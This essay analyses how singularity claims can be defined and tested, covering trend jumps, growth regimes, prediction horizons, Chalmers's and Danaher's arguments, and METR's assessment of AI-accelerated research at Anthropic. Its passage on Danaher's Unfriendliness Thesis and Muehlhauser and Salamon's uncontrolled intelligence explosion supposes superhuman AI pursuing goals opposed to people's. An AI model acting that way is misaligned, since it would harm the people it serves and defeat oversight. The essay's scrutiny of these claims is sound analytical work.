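The stated margin of 5.5 years was also far too narrow. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, shows that a doomsday around 2100 fits the data reasonably well too, if k is 1.17. The margin allowed for scatter in the data but not for the possibility that the equation was wrong. Von Foerster and his students thought they were extrapolating only slightly, since 2026 was just 4 per cent further from the birth of Christ than their last data point. But on their curve, population had doubled only about five times in almost two thousand years and would have to double infinitely many times in the next 68.

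According to Birchenall, they mistook the conditions of their own time for permanent ones. He adds that someone extending Neolithic trends from 200 BC would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

It isn't clear that von Foerster believed in his doomsday. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) regards the article as tongue-in-cheek and thinks its author expected some limit to intervene. The forecast was also conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia. The article recommended preventing the disaster by halving the birth rate, which is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily. The forecast can therefore be defended on the grounds that its condition wasn't met, as can any forecast that assumes a trend will continue. This defense doesn't extend to the equation itself, which makes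 the growth rate rise with the number of people. Since the 1960s, the number of people has risen while the growth rate has fallen.

Other writers have tried to save the model. Sandberg describes a version by Kapitza that allows for the limits of human reproduction, which removes the infinity and puts the turning point of population growth at about 2000. Francis Heylighen argues that the slowdown is compatible with the general model if parents now have fewer children and invest more in each. Either may be right, but readers can tell that these are new claims because the original came with an equation, three constants and a date. If the 1960 article had said only that population growth was approaching a crisis, its defenders could still make the same claim today.

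## Specifying a break in human history

A quantity can grow very fast without ending human history as people know it, so a definition also has to specify the break. Writers use "discontinuity" to mean at least three things. A trend jump is a sudden advance far beyond what earlier progress would lead people to expect. A change of regime is a lasting shift to much faster growth. A prediction horizon is a point beyond which people today cannot foresee events. A claim of discontinuity can be true in one sense and false in another, and testing each sense requires different observations.

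### Trend jumps

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for jumps, to learn how likely one is in artificial intelligence. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early an advance arrived. In one example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

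AI Impacts calls a jump large if it represents at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have included the new point, which is a matter of judgement. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years, and 12 contained a jump that was both large and robust. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats these results as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for an average of only 14 per cent of the progress in a trend.

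*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused all the large robust jumps. The most momentous was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress.

Most of the others mattered much less. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, represented 2,085 years of progress in the speed of short messages, but it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words and failed after about a month. But AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis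 when penicillin arrived, or in image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the competition that helped start the present boom in AI. The image recognition trend had only two years of earlier data, however.

A trend jump is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a break in history. A definition that relies on a trend jump needs a quantity whose jump would itself be momentous. AI Impacts mentions the percentage of the world's wealth owned by a single entity, which would be a better choice than a test score.

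A jump on one measure can also come from gradual progress on another. Early aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range, but they couldn't compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Intercontinental missiles later broke the record for delivering weapons in much the same way. Grace points out that somebody comparing the trends for rockets and planes could have forecast that jump. So a trend jump need not involve a prediction horizon.

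The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against a linear or exponential trend, it was around 400 years ahead of its time. But the sizes of the Royal Navy's largest warships fit a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. No ship of the 1850s could have been much further ahead of the curve, because it predicted ships of every size by the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

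The same limit applies to any hyperbolic forecast. If the formula reaches infinity in 2045, nothing that happens in 2040 can be more than five years ahead of the forecast. Defining the break as a large jump above forecast hyperbolic growth therefore leaves almost no room for the break to occur. The definition has to compare growth with an older, slower trend.

### Changes of regime

Some of the events on AI Impacts' list began periods of faster progress. The record temperature for a superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The total number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. A lasting increase in the rate of progress eventually adds more than a single jump. If progress becomes ten times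 faster, each year brings nine extra years of progress at the old rate, and after about eleven years the gain exceeds a century.

The best-known model of such changes is Robin Hanson's, which divides economic history into three phases: hunting, farming and industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes a singularity as an "overwhelming departure" from earlier trends and compares it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) calls the phases growth modes. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred during each. Farming largely replaced hunting, which made that transition sharp. Industry worked alongside farming, so the industrial revolution was smoother.

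Hanson explains changes in the speed of growth by two opposing forces. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy lets people explore more ideas, which speeds it up. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he estimates that a new transition like the last two would make growth 60 to 250 times faster, so that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would take between a week and a month to double. But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier paper, which gives nine days to about five weeks.

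Two transitions are thin evidence for a third, and Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" one within the next century. His conclusion, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, assumes that growth comes in exponential modes and that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones.

The first assumption is open to dispute. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post based on the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, lists how long each doubling of world output took from the year 0 to 1975: about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. After that, doublings took longer again. These figures show growth speeding up over many centuries, and it is hard to find a date when one mode gave way to another. A contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online discussion, thinks the data are so bad that we may learn no more from advanced mathematics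 than from an informal argument.

A definition can avoid this dispute by setting a growth rate without saying how many times the rate has changed before. For example, it might require inflation-adjusted world output to start from a record level, double within two years, and double again within the next two. Starting from a record level rules out recovery from a slump, and the second doubling rules out a single brief boom.

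Choosing the rate still takes some care. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, suggests that if computers came to dominate the economy, it might double about as fast as computing power does, every one and a half to two years. That would be roughly ten times faster than today and would meet the two-year standard, but it would be far slower than Hanson's doubling time of weeks. Chaisson, who thinks the coming change is one milestone among many, could accept this kind of definition, since it treats the singularity as an event like the spread of farming.

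### A century in a decade

Economic output may be slow to reflect new technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses technological progress itself as the measure. It describes a hypothetical decade in which people invent and discover everything that would otherwise take until 2125 at the past century's rate of progress.

The paper illustrates the idea by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

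If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. The paper predicts a break because people and institutions would not keep pace with the technology. It compares the mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Progress ten times faster would take far more than ten times the research, because new ideas become harder to find and extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The paper estimates that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year, whereas it now grows by less than 5 per cent a year. According to the paper, AI could supply the difference. Even in its conservative scenario, the research effort of AI systems grows fivefold a year once it matches that of human researchers, which in the paper's model produces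 more than 300 years' worth of progress in a decade. The paper also considers that slow experiments and scarce equipment might raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, and still judges a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

That argument is about research effort, but the definition depends on the technology that research produces. A century of technological progress has no agreed unit of measurement. The paper averages over fields, which allows for the possibility that mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up the total while medicine and particle physics stood still.

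AI Impacts' method is one way to measure the result. Suppose the two sides choose five fields and find that, over ten years, mathematics makes 300 years' worth of progress at its old rate, computing 200, energy 20, farming 10 and medicine none. The average is 106 years, so the advocate wins. The median is 20 years, so the critic wins. Before the decade starts, the two sides would have to agree on the fields, how to measure each one, and whether to use the average or the median.

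### Vinge's prediction horizon

In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set stories about superhuman beings millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. He thought a human mind running at high speed would be superhuman only in a weak sense. Running a dog's mind for a thousand years would not produce a single human insight, and he expected strongly superhuman minds to differ from ours as profoundly as ours differ from a dog's.

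Five years later Hanson organised a debate about the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people to comment and that 13 did. Vinge replied to each, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Those who did not comment include I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, so the 13 may not represent informed opinion at the time.

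In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that, once it existed, progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He noted that people he had talked to before had mostly doubted that machines could match humans, whereas the commenters most often objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He also said he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

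Hanson had argued that people, unlike goldfish, can reason abstractly, so they could understand a superior mind at least in general terms. Vinge admitted he had no decisive reply. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He thought the conscious part of a superhuman mind might resemble a human one, but with extraordinarily good intuition.

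This concession made the claim easier to believe but harder to test. In a post from the discussion, *Singularity* (1998), Hanson accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable" and found it hard to object to the milder phrase. Nine days later Vinge wrote, in a message Hanson forwarded to the list, that his two claims did not specify what the post-human world would be like. Hanson gave up, and Lorrey's reply, *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), quotes him as saying that he had wrongly assumed Vinge had a specific enough concept for a focused discussion. Hanson now thought Vinge's "singularity" seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

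Two of the comments point to what was missing. Nick Bostrom asked whether, if superintelligence arrived and quickly transformed the world in predictable ways, we should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had misdescribed it. Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer, and he added that most people had already reached that point.

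Chislenko's remark shows why a prediction horizon, as people usually state it, cannot be neutral. An engineer who has used an unreleased AI system can foresee some of next year's developments that will astonish her neighbour, so the singularity could have happened for him but not for her. An advocate can choose the neighbour as the observer and declare the singularity complete, while a critic can choose the engineer, or a future engineer with better theories, and say that it never will be. The claim is also trivial if any prediction horizon is enough, because everyone already has one. Nobody in 1900, for example, could have described the internet.

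### Measuring how far ahead people can see

Another commenter, the physicist Michael Nielsen, argued that predictability is a matter of degree. Few people were certain that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 presidential election, but it was reasonable to give him a much better chance than Bob Dole. If Nielsen is right, it may be possible to measure whether people are becoming less able to predict the future.

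Weather forecasters judge their work against a simple baseline, such as the average weather for the time of year. A similar test could apply to the singularity, though the version proposed here is not established. Each year a panel would forecast the same published quantities, such as energy use, life expectancy and employment in certain jobs, for various numbers of years ahead. The baseline would assume that recent trends continue. The panel's horizon would be the longest period over which its forecasts still beat the baseline. For a singularity to have occurred, that horizon would have to shrink to a length agreed in advance.

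The following table gives invented average errors, in per cent, for two panels, one working now and one twenty years later.

| Years ahead | Panel now | Trend now | Later panel | Later trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 20 | 24 |
| 5 | 19 | 22 | 62 | 55 |
| 10 | 41 | 40 | 150 | 130 |

The horizon within which a panel beats the trend has shrunk from five years for the present panel to two for the later one.

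If every quantity on the list followed its trend perfectly, no panel could beat the trend, so the measured horizon would be zero even though the future would be completely predictable. The test should therefore also require the baseline's errors to grow at the same time, as they do in the table.

The panel is still an observer, so the rules must specify who may sit on it and what tools they may use. If its members can consult AI systems, their horizon might grow even as people without AI become unable to foresee what is coming. Vinge was concerned about what humans can understand, so a panel without AI is closer to his meaning, but both kinds of panel would be worth running.

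Other limits are harder to remove. Wars and epidemics also shorten the horizon, at least for a while. Nobody can score a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed. The list can include only things that people already know to ask about, so it may miss the developments Vinge had in mind. And a panel could forecast employment correctly without understanding anything about the machines that were changing it, so the test makes the claim about prediction checkable but not the claim about understanding.

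### Inside and outside observers

Hutter argues that an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone being able to observe it. He imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world on computers that keep getting faster, while humans watch from outside.

If the faster computers speed up the whole virtual world equally, its inhabitants notice no change inside it, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. They see only the outside world slowing down. If the extra computing power goes into creating more inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent either, although the society as a whole might.

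At first, the people outside can record events and study them in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. The software minds also have reason to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that the outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence, and they might take it for some unusual physical process.

Hutter calls these scenarios caricatures, and real systems would mix them. His argument is also weaker against a change of regime than against a claim about intelligence. If the computers spread by turning more and more matter into machines, people outside could see that and would soon be competing with them for resources. Growth in energy use or industrial output would remain measurable even if nobody understood what the machines were doing.

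The definition must specify whose time it uses to measure growth. In Chalmers's speed explosion, growth is only exponential in the designers' subjective time, with a doubling every two years, but it reaches infinity after four years of calendar time. One of the designers could therefore truthfully deny that the growth rate had changed. Calendar time is the sensible choice for a forecast about human history.

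### Claims that the singularity has begun

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. By July 2026 he was saying that the singularity was under way and had no single tipping point. Whether he is right depends on which kind of break he means.

Evidence of a trend jump would be a quantity that moved far ahead of its earlier trend at about that time. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-6 Astra gained its 17-point lead over GPT-5 in 13 months. That gain would have taken about 20 months at the earlier rate of about 10 points a year, so Astra was about seven months early. To be ten years early, it would have needed a score of about 260 instead of 167. Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show a jump in AI Impacts' sense either, because the test dates from 2026 and has no long trend to compare them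 with. Altman's denial of a tipping point suggests he doesn't mean a trend jump.

A change of regime fits Altman's words better, since the industrial revolution had no tipping point either. Confirming it would require world output to start doubling every few years, or a set of technologies chosen in advance to show something like the century of progress in a decade that Forethought describes. World output has recently grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Altman could reply that a takeoff begins before it shows up in the economy. That may be true, but until he gives a date by which it should show up, no evidence could count against his claim.

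Altman's phrase "event horizon" may instead mean that the singularity has become unavoidable, not that it has already happened. A spaceship that crosses the event horizon of a black hole can no longer escape, though the crew may notice nothing unusual at the time. In 2012, Hutter thought that a singularity might already be unavoidable because governments find it so hard to resist technology and market forces, but that the answer depends on how much free will one attributes to society. A lasting worldwide halt to AI development would refute the claim that the singularity is unavoidable, but continued development would not prove it, since people may continue something that they could have stopped.

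Vinge had suggested signs that a singularity was approaching. One was lasting technological unemployment. Another was that engineers would build very large systems with less deterministic, more biological methods, so that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. AlexNet's victory came 14 years later, and engineers now train neural networks instead of specifying their behaviour step by step, so the second sign has arguably appeared roughly on time. This supports the view that a singularity is approaching, but Vinge did not offer the sign as proof that one had arrived.

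If Altman means a prediction horizon, people should have become worse at forecasting, relative to a simple baseline, since the middle of 2025. His essay fits poorly with this, because in it he predicts that AI systems will produce new insights in 2026 and that robots may do useful work in the physical world in 2027. Anyone can already score one-year forecasts from the summer of 2025 and compare them with those from earlier years, but the five-year forecasts can't be scored until 2030.

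## Separating supported claims from speculation

Forecasts of the singularity usually combine claims that have very different levels of support. Here is an invented example: "AI systems went from three-minute tasks to three-hour tasks in under three years, so they will soon do a month's work unaided. They will then take over AI research, and superintelligence will follow within a year." Nearly all the evidence for this forecast concerns its first clause.

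A reader can grade a singularity forecast by splitting it into claims that could each be true or false on their own. The reader then labels each claim as a definition, an observation, an extrapolation, a conditional argument or a conjecture, and notes what supports it.

| Claim | Kind | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A system's time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes on half its attempts | Definition | None needed, but everyone has to keep to it |
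| The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 214 minutes in August 2025 | Observation | METR's tests, with a later correction of up to 20 per cent |
| It will reach 160 hours, a working month, around November 2027 | Extrapolation | The same tests, if the horizon keeps doubling every five months |
| If AI systems can do a month's work unaided, they can take over AI research | Conditional argument | Any reasons for thinking that research consists of such tasks |
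| Superintelligence will follow within a year | Conjecture | None offered |

The whole forecast comes true only if all its claims do, so it can't be more probable than its least probable claim. Even if METR's measurements are excellent, they don't support the claim in the last row.

Each claim's mark shows how a critic could dispute it. Disputing an observation requires finding fault with the measurement. A critic of an extrapolation can accept every measurement and deny that the trend will last, and a critic of a conditional argument can grant the "if" and deny that the rest follows. Marks can also change with time. By the end of 2027, the horizon for that year will be an observation, if METR has tasks long enough to measure it. Marking a claim as a conjecture means only that nobody has yet given a reason to expect it, and it may well come true.

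### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers set out his argument for an intelligence explosion as premises and a conclusion so that opponents could see exactly what they would have to deny. His three levels are AI (average human level), AI+ (above every human) and AI++ (superintelligence).

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
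4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is only as good as its support for each of them. One of Chalmers's arguments for the first premise has three steps. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that obey natural laws. Biology and physics support this claim. The second is that people will be able to simulate that machine closely, which is an extrapolation from their growing understanding of living things. The third is that such a simulation will be an AI. This is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone and a close simulation would behave much like a person. A critic of this argument will therefore probably do best to attack the second step.

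His second premise is also mainly an extrapolation. He finds it natural to expect AI+ soon after AI, given how computer technology has always advanced. The third premise rests on Good's conditional argument about machines that design better machines. It goes furthest beyond experience, since nobody has yet seen a machine more intelligent than every human.

Chalmers deliberately chose loose time limits. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He contrasts this with bolder advocates: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021. Both dates have passed, but neither failure counts against Chalmers's premises. However, a claim that allows centuries is very hard to refute. If "within centuries" means 300 years, nobody can refute his first premise on grounds of lateness before 2310.

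He also gave a personal estimate in 2010, saying he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not by 2100. This estimate is separate from his argument, and someone could accept either one while rejecting the other.

### Absent defeaters

Chalmers qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. A defeater can be a motive, as when people or machines decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research, or a circumstance, such as a nuclear war that destroys the laboratories.

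Chalmers deliberately limits defeaters to things that stop people from using a capacity they have to create AI. If anything that would prevent a singularity counted as a defeater, his conclusion would be that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it, which no critic could deny. Under his narrower definition, the argument can fail. Suppose researchers work on AI for three centuries, with plenty of money and no wars, and never find the right algorithms because they lack the capacity to. No defeater has intervened, so the first premise is false.

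In a footnote, Chalmers admits that the line between unfavourable circumstances and a missing capacity is blurred, and that resource limits could fall on either side. For example, the next generation of machines might need more electricity than the world can generate. An advocate could say that the engineers had the capacity to build them and lacked only the power stations, so a defeater intervened and the argument still holds. A critic could reply that people who cannot power a machine cannot build it, so the argument has failed.

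Chalmers says that whether a shortage counts as a defeater won't matter much for his purposes. It matters a good deal for a neutral definition, because shortages of chips, energy or money are among the most likely reasons for progress to stall, and advocates and critics could each classify a shortage afterwards to suit themselves. They could agree in advance, for instance, that a shortage counts as a defeater only if it has an outside cause, such as a war or a trade embargo, and not if the machines need more than an undisturbed economy can supply.

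Even with a clear list of defeaters, turning Chalmers's argument into a forecast requires an estimate of how likely they are. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence this century if no defeater intervenes, and a 30 per cent chance that one does and prevents it. The overall chance of superintelligence is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. An advocate who gives 60 per cent as the chance of a singularity has ignored the condition that no defeater intervenes, and so has a critic who thinks that a worldwide ban on AI research would refute Chalmers.

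### Explosion, danger and inevitability

People often combine the idea of an intelligence explosion with the claims that it would be a disaster and that nobody can stop it. The legal scholar John Danaher separates these three ideas in *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (2012).

- The Explosion Thesis: each AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources.
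- The Unfriendliness Thesis: any AI more intelligent than people will very probably have goals opposed to ours, or act against our goals.
- The Inevitability Thesis: the creation of an unfriendly AI of this kind is unavoidable.

Each thesis is one point on a scale. The explosion is followed by progressively weaker outcomes: machines that surpass people but start no chain of improvements, machines that only match people, and no such machines at all. Inevitability also has degrees, since people might be unable to prevent an unfriendly machine but able to contain it. Someone who accepts all three theses in their strong form expects a catastrophe, while accepting the first but thinking developers can make the machines friendly gives grounds for cautious optimism.

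Danaher put the chance of machines more intelligent than people at about 75 per cent and thought it more likely than not that a highly competent machine would have goals opposed to ours. If "more likely than not" means 60 per cent, the chance of an unfriendly superhuman machine is 45 per cent. He could therefore believe both claims and still expect that no such machine will appear. He declined to estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion because it depended on too many things he didn't know.

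His separation isn't quite complete, because the Inevitability Thesis mentions unfriendliness. Someone who thinks superhuman machines are inevitable but will be kind to us has to reject the thesis. It would be cleaner to ask separately whether people can avoid building such machines and what the machines would want.

In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon also separated the likelihood of an intelligence explosion from its danger. They claimed that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that an explosion would follow it. Their third claim was that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

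They also said they were not assuming that Moore's law would continue, that technology grows exponentially, that intelligent machines would be conscious, or even that AI progress would speed up. Proof that transistors have stopped shrinking, or that no computer can feel pain, would therefore not refute their claims. Their wording is less careful about probability. "A substantial chance" might mean 10 per cent to one reader and 60 to another, so two people could accept the same claim and disagree about the forecast.

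### Five steps at 80 per cent

Muehlhauser and Salamon also refused to tell detailed stories about the future, because a story can be improbable even if each of its steps is probable. Suppose a forecast has five steps:

1. Computing power keeps getting cheaper.
2. Machines match people at AI research.
3. Companies hand their research over to the machines.
4. Each generation of machines designs a better one.
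5. The results transform the world economy.

If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true is about 33 per cent. A reader who finds every step convincing will tend to believe the story, although it is about twice as likely to fail as to come true.

Critics can misuse the same arithmetic. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won it. One surprise doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but the method had an obvious weakness. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. The 80 per cent figures have to account for this, which people who estimate each step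 separately often forget. Anyone can also make a forecast look very unlikely by splitting it into twenty steps and giving each no more than 90 per cent.

The multiplication also covers only one route. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that an intelligence explosion could happen in several ways, much as eyes evolved many times. With three independent routes at 33 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent. But real routes share steps. If all three depend on the same final step, which has an 80 per cent chance of success, and each route's overall chance is still 33 per cent, the figure drops to about 64 per cent. A fair estimate therefore requires listing the routes and the steps they share.

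### What follows an "if"

In a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a different error, which he called a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". A writer claims that if some technology becomes possible, it will have certain consequences. The consequences are dramatic, so everyone discusses them, and by the end they assume the technology is coming. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote Nordmann's phrase in their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI.

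Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2035, and an 80 per cent chance of mass unemployment if it arrives. The chance of mass unemployment by this route is then 8 per cent, but a reader who has spent an hour on the economics of a world without jobs may remember only the 80 per cent figure.

Planning for something improbable can still be reasonable. People insure their homes against fires that most of them will never have. Chalmers thinks even a small chance of a singularity would justify working out what forms it might take. Danaher says that a 10 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion is enough to deserve attention, whereas the chance that his car will suddenly turn into a shark is not. He admits he can't say how likely something must be to deserve attention.

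This reply is sound, but it does not answer Nordmann's complaint, because planning depends on how likely the condition is, which the error ignores. Suppose mass unemployment would cost £100 billion and a £1 billion retraining scheme would halve the damage. At a probability of 8 per cent, the scheme saves £4 billion on average. At 1 per cent, it saves £0.5 billion, which is less than it costs. Someone who forgets the "if" and uses 80 per cent would pay up to £40 billion for it.

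Bareis and colleagues also report the objection that attention to uncontrollable AI draws money and regulation away from harms AI is already causing. This objection is fair, and it applies even when the estimated probabilities of uncontrollable AI are right. Bareis and colleagues go too far when they say that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged for plausibility. This is true of some whole scenarios, but a scenario often contains claims that people can check, and some of those claims are now about the present.

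### Whether self-improvement has started

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay that recursive self-improvement was already "starting to happen" across the industry. He added that it was not yet fully autonomous, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Whether Amodei was right depends first on how recursive self-improvement is defined. In June, his own company's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet". A partly autonomous form doesn't meet Anthropic's definition, so Amodei must have had a looser sense in mind.

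A very loose definition of recursive self-improvement would make any claim that it occurs true by default. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) note that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. That could cover almost every technology in human history, including computers, which engineers have used to design other computers for decades. Cunningham and colleagues focus instead on a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough for that.

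In September, Anthropic reported that its AI system, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is an observation, but a soft one, because Anthropic rated the work with its own models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that people also supervised the work.

Even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work without taking up any human time, and people did the rest exactly as before, the company would get through only about 1.35 times as much work (1 divided by 0.74). A larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with the work people still lead.

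### How much faster

The best evidence on the speed-up at Anthropic comes from an outside group, METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models at roughly twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

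Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other analyses of the company give different numbers.

| Speed-up | What it describes |
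|---|---|
| 1.9 | Index scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate when it includes other companies' models |
| 1.4 | The philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the index scores, which allows for a one-off jump |
| 12 | How much more productive employees said they were with the best internal model |

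The last number doesn't belong with the others. It comes from informal polls of employees, and Infobae reports that METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Little effort went into the polls, and a person who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiment to finish.

Ord's lower figure is a serious challenge. One model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a single jump in ability. If that jump is accounted for, the rest of the line is less steep. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could show a single step and no faster trend, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. 80,000 Hours quotes another reply, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores,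 which were only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

That reply may be correct, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much".

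The published evidence supports a speed-up more firmly than a doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's results range from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The results also come largely from tasks with clear answers, such as coding problems, and messier work may not have sped up as much. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

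METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. This estimate is more a conditional argument than an observation. If METR has correctly judged how much hiring, data and new ideas contributed, AI explains most of the rest. METR thinks those other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

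### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress accelerated by automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the policy's definition of doubled progress, which is as much progress in one year "as one would see in two years at baseline". Doubling each researcher's productivity is not enough. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. A single model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but Anthropic says its newest model is not close to being able to do this.

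In August Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed that threshold. METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

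On 10 November Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had now met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner gives a good reason for the rule. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act too late.

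As a claim about the world, though, the determination is an extrapolation, so it doesn't prove that AI has already doubled the pace of research. The filing doesn't name any future models or give a size or date for the expected speed-up, and METR says that redactions kept it from sharing forecasts for future models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a product is improving fast. But the threshold also commits the company to plans for tighter security and monitoring, so it has conflicting interests.

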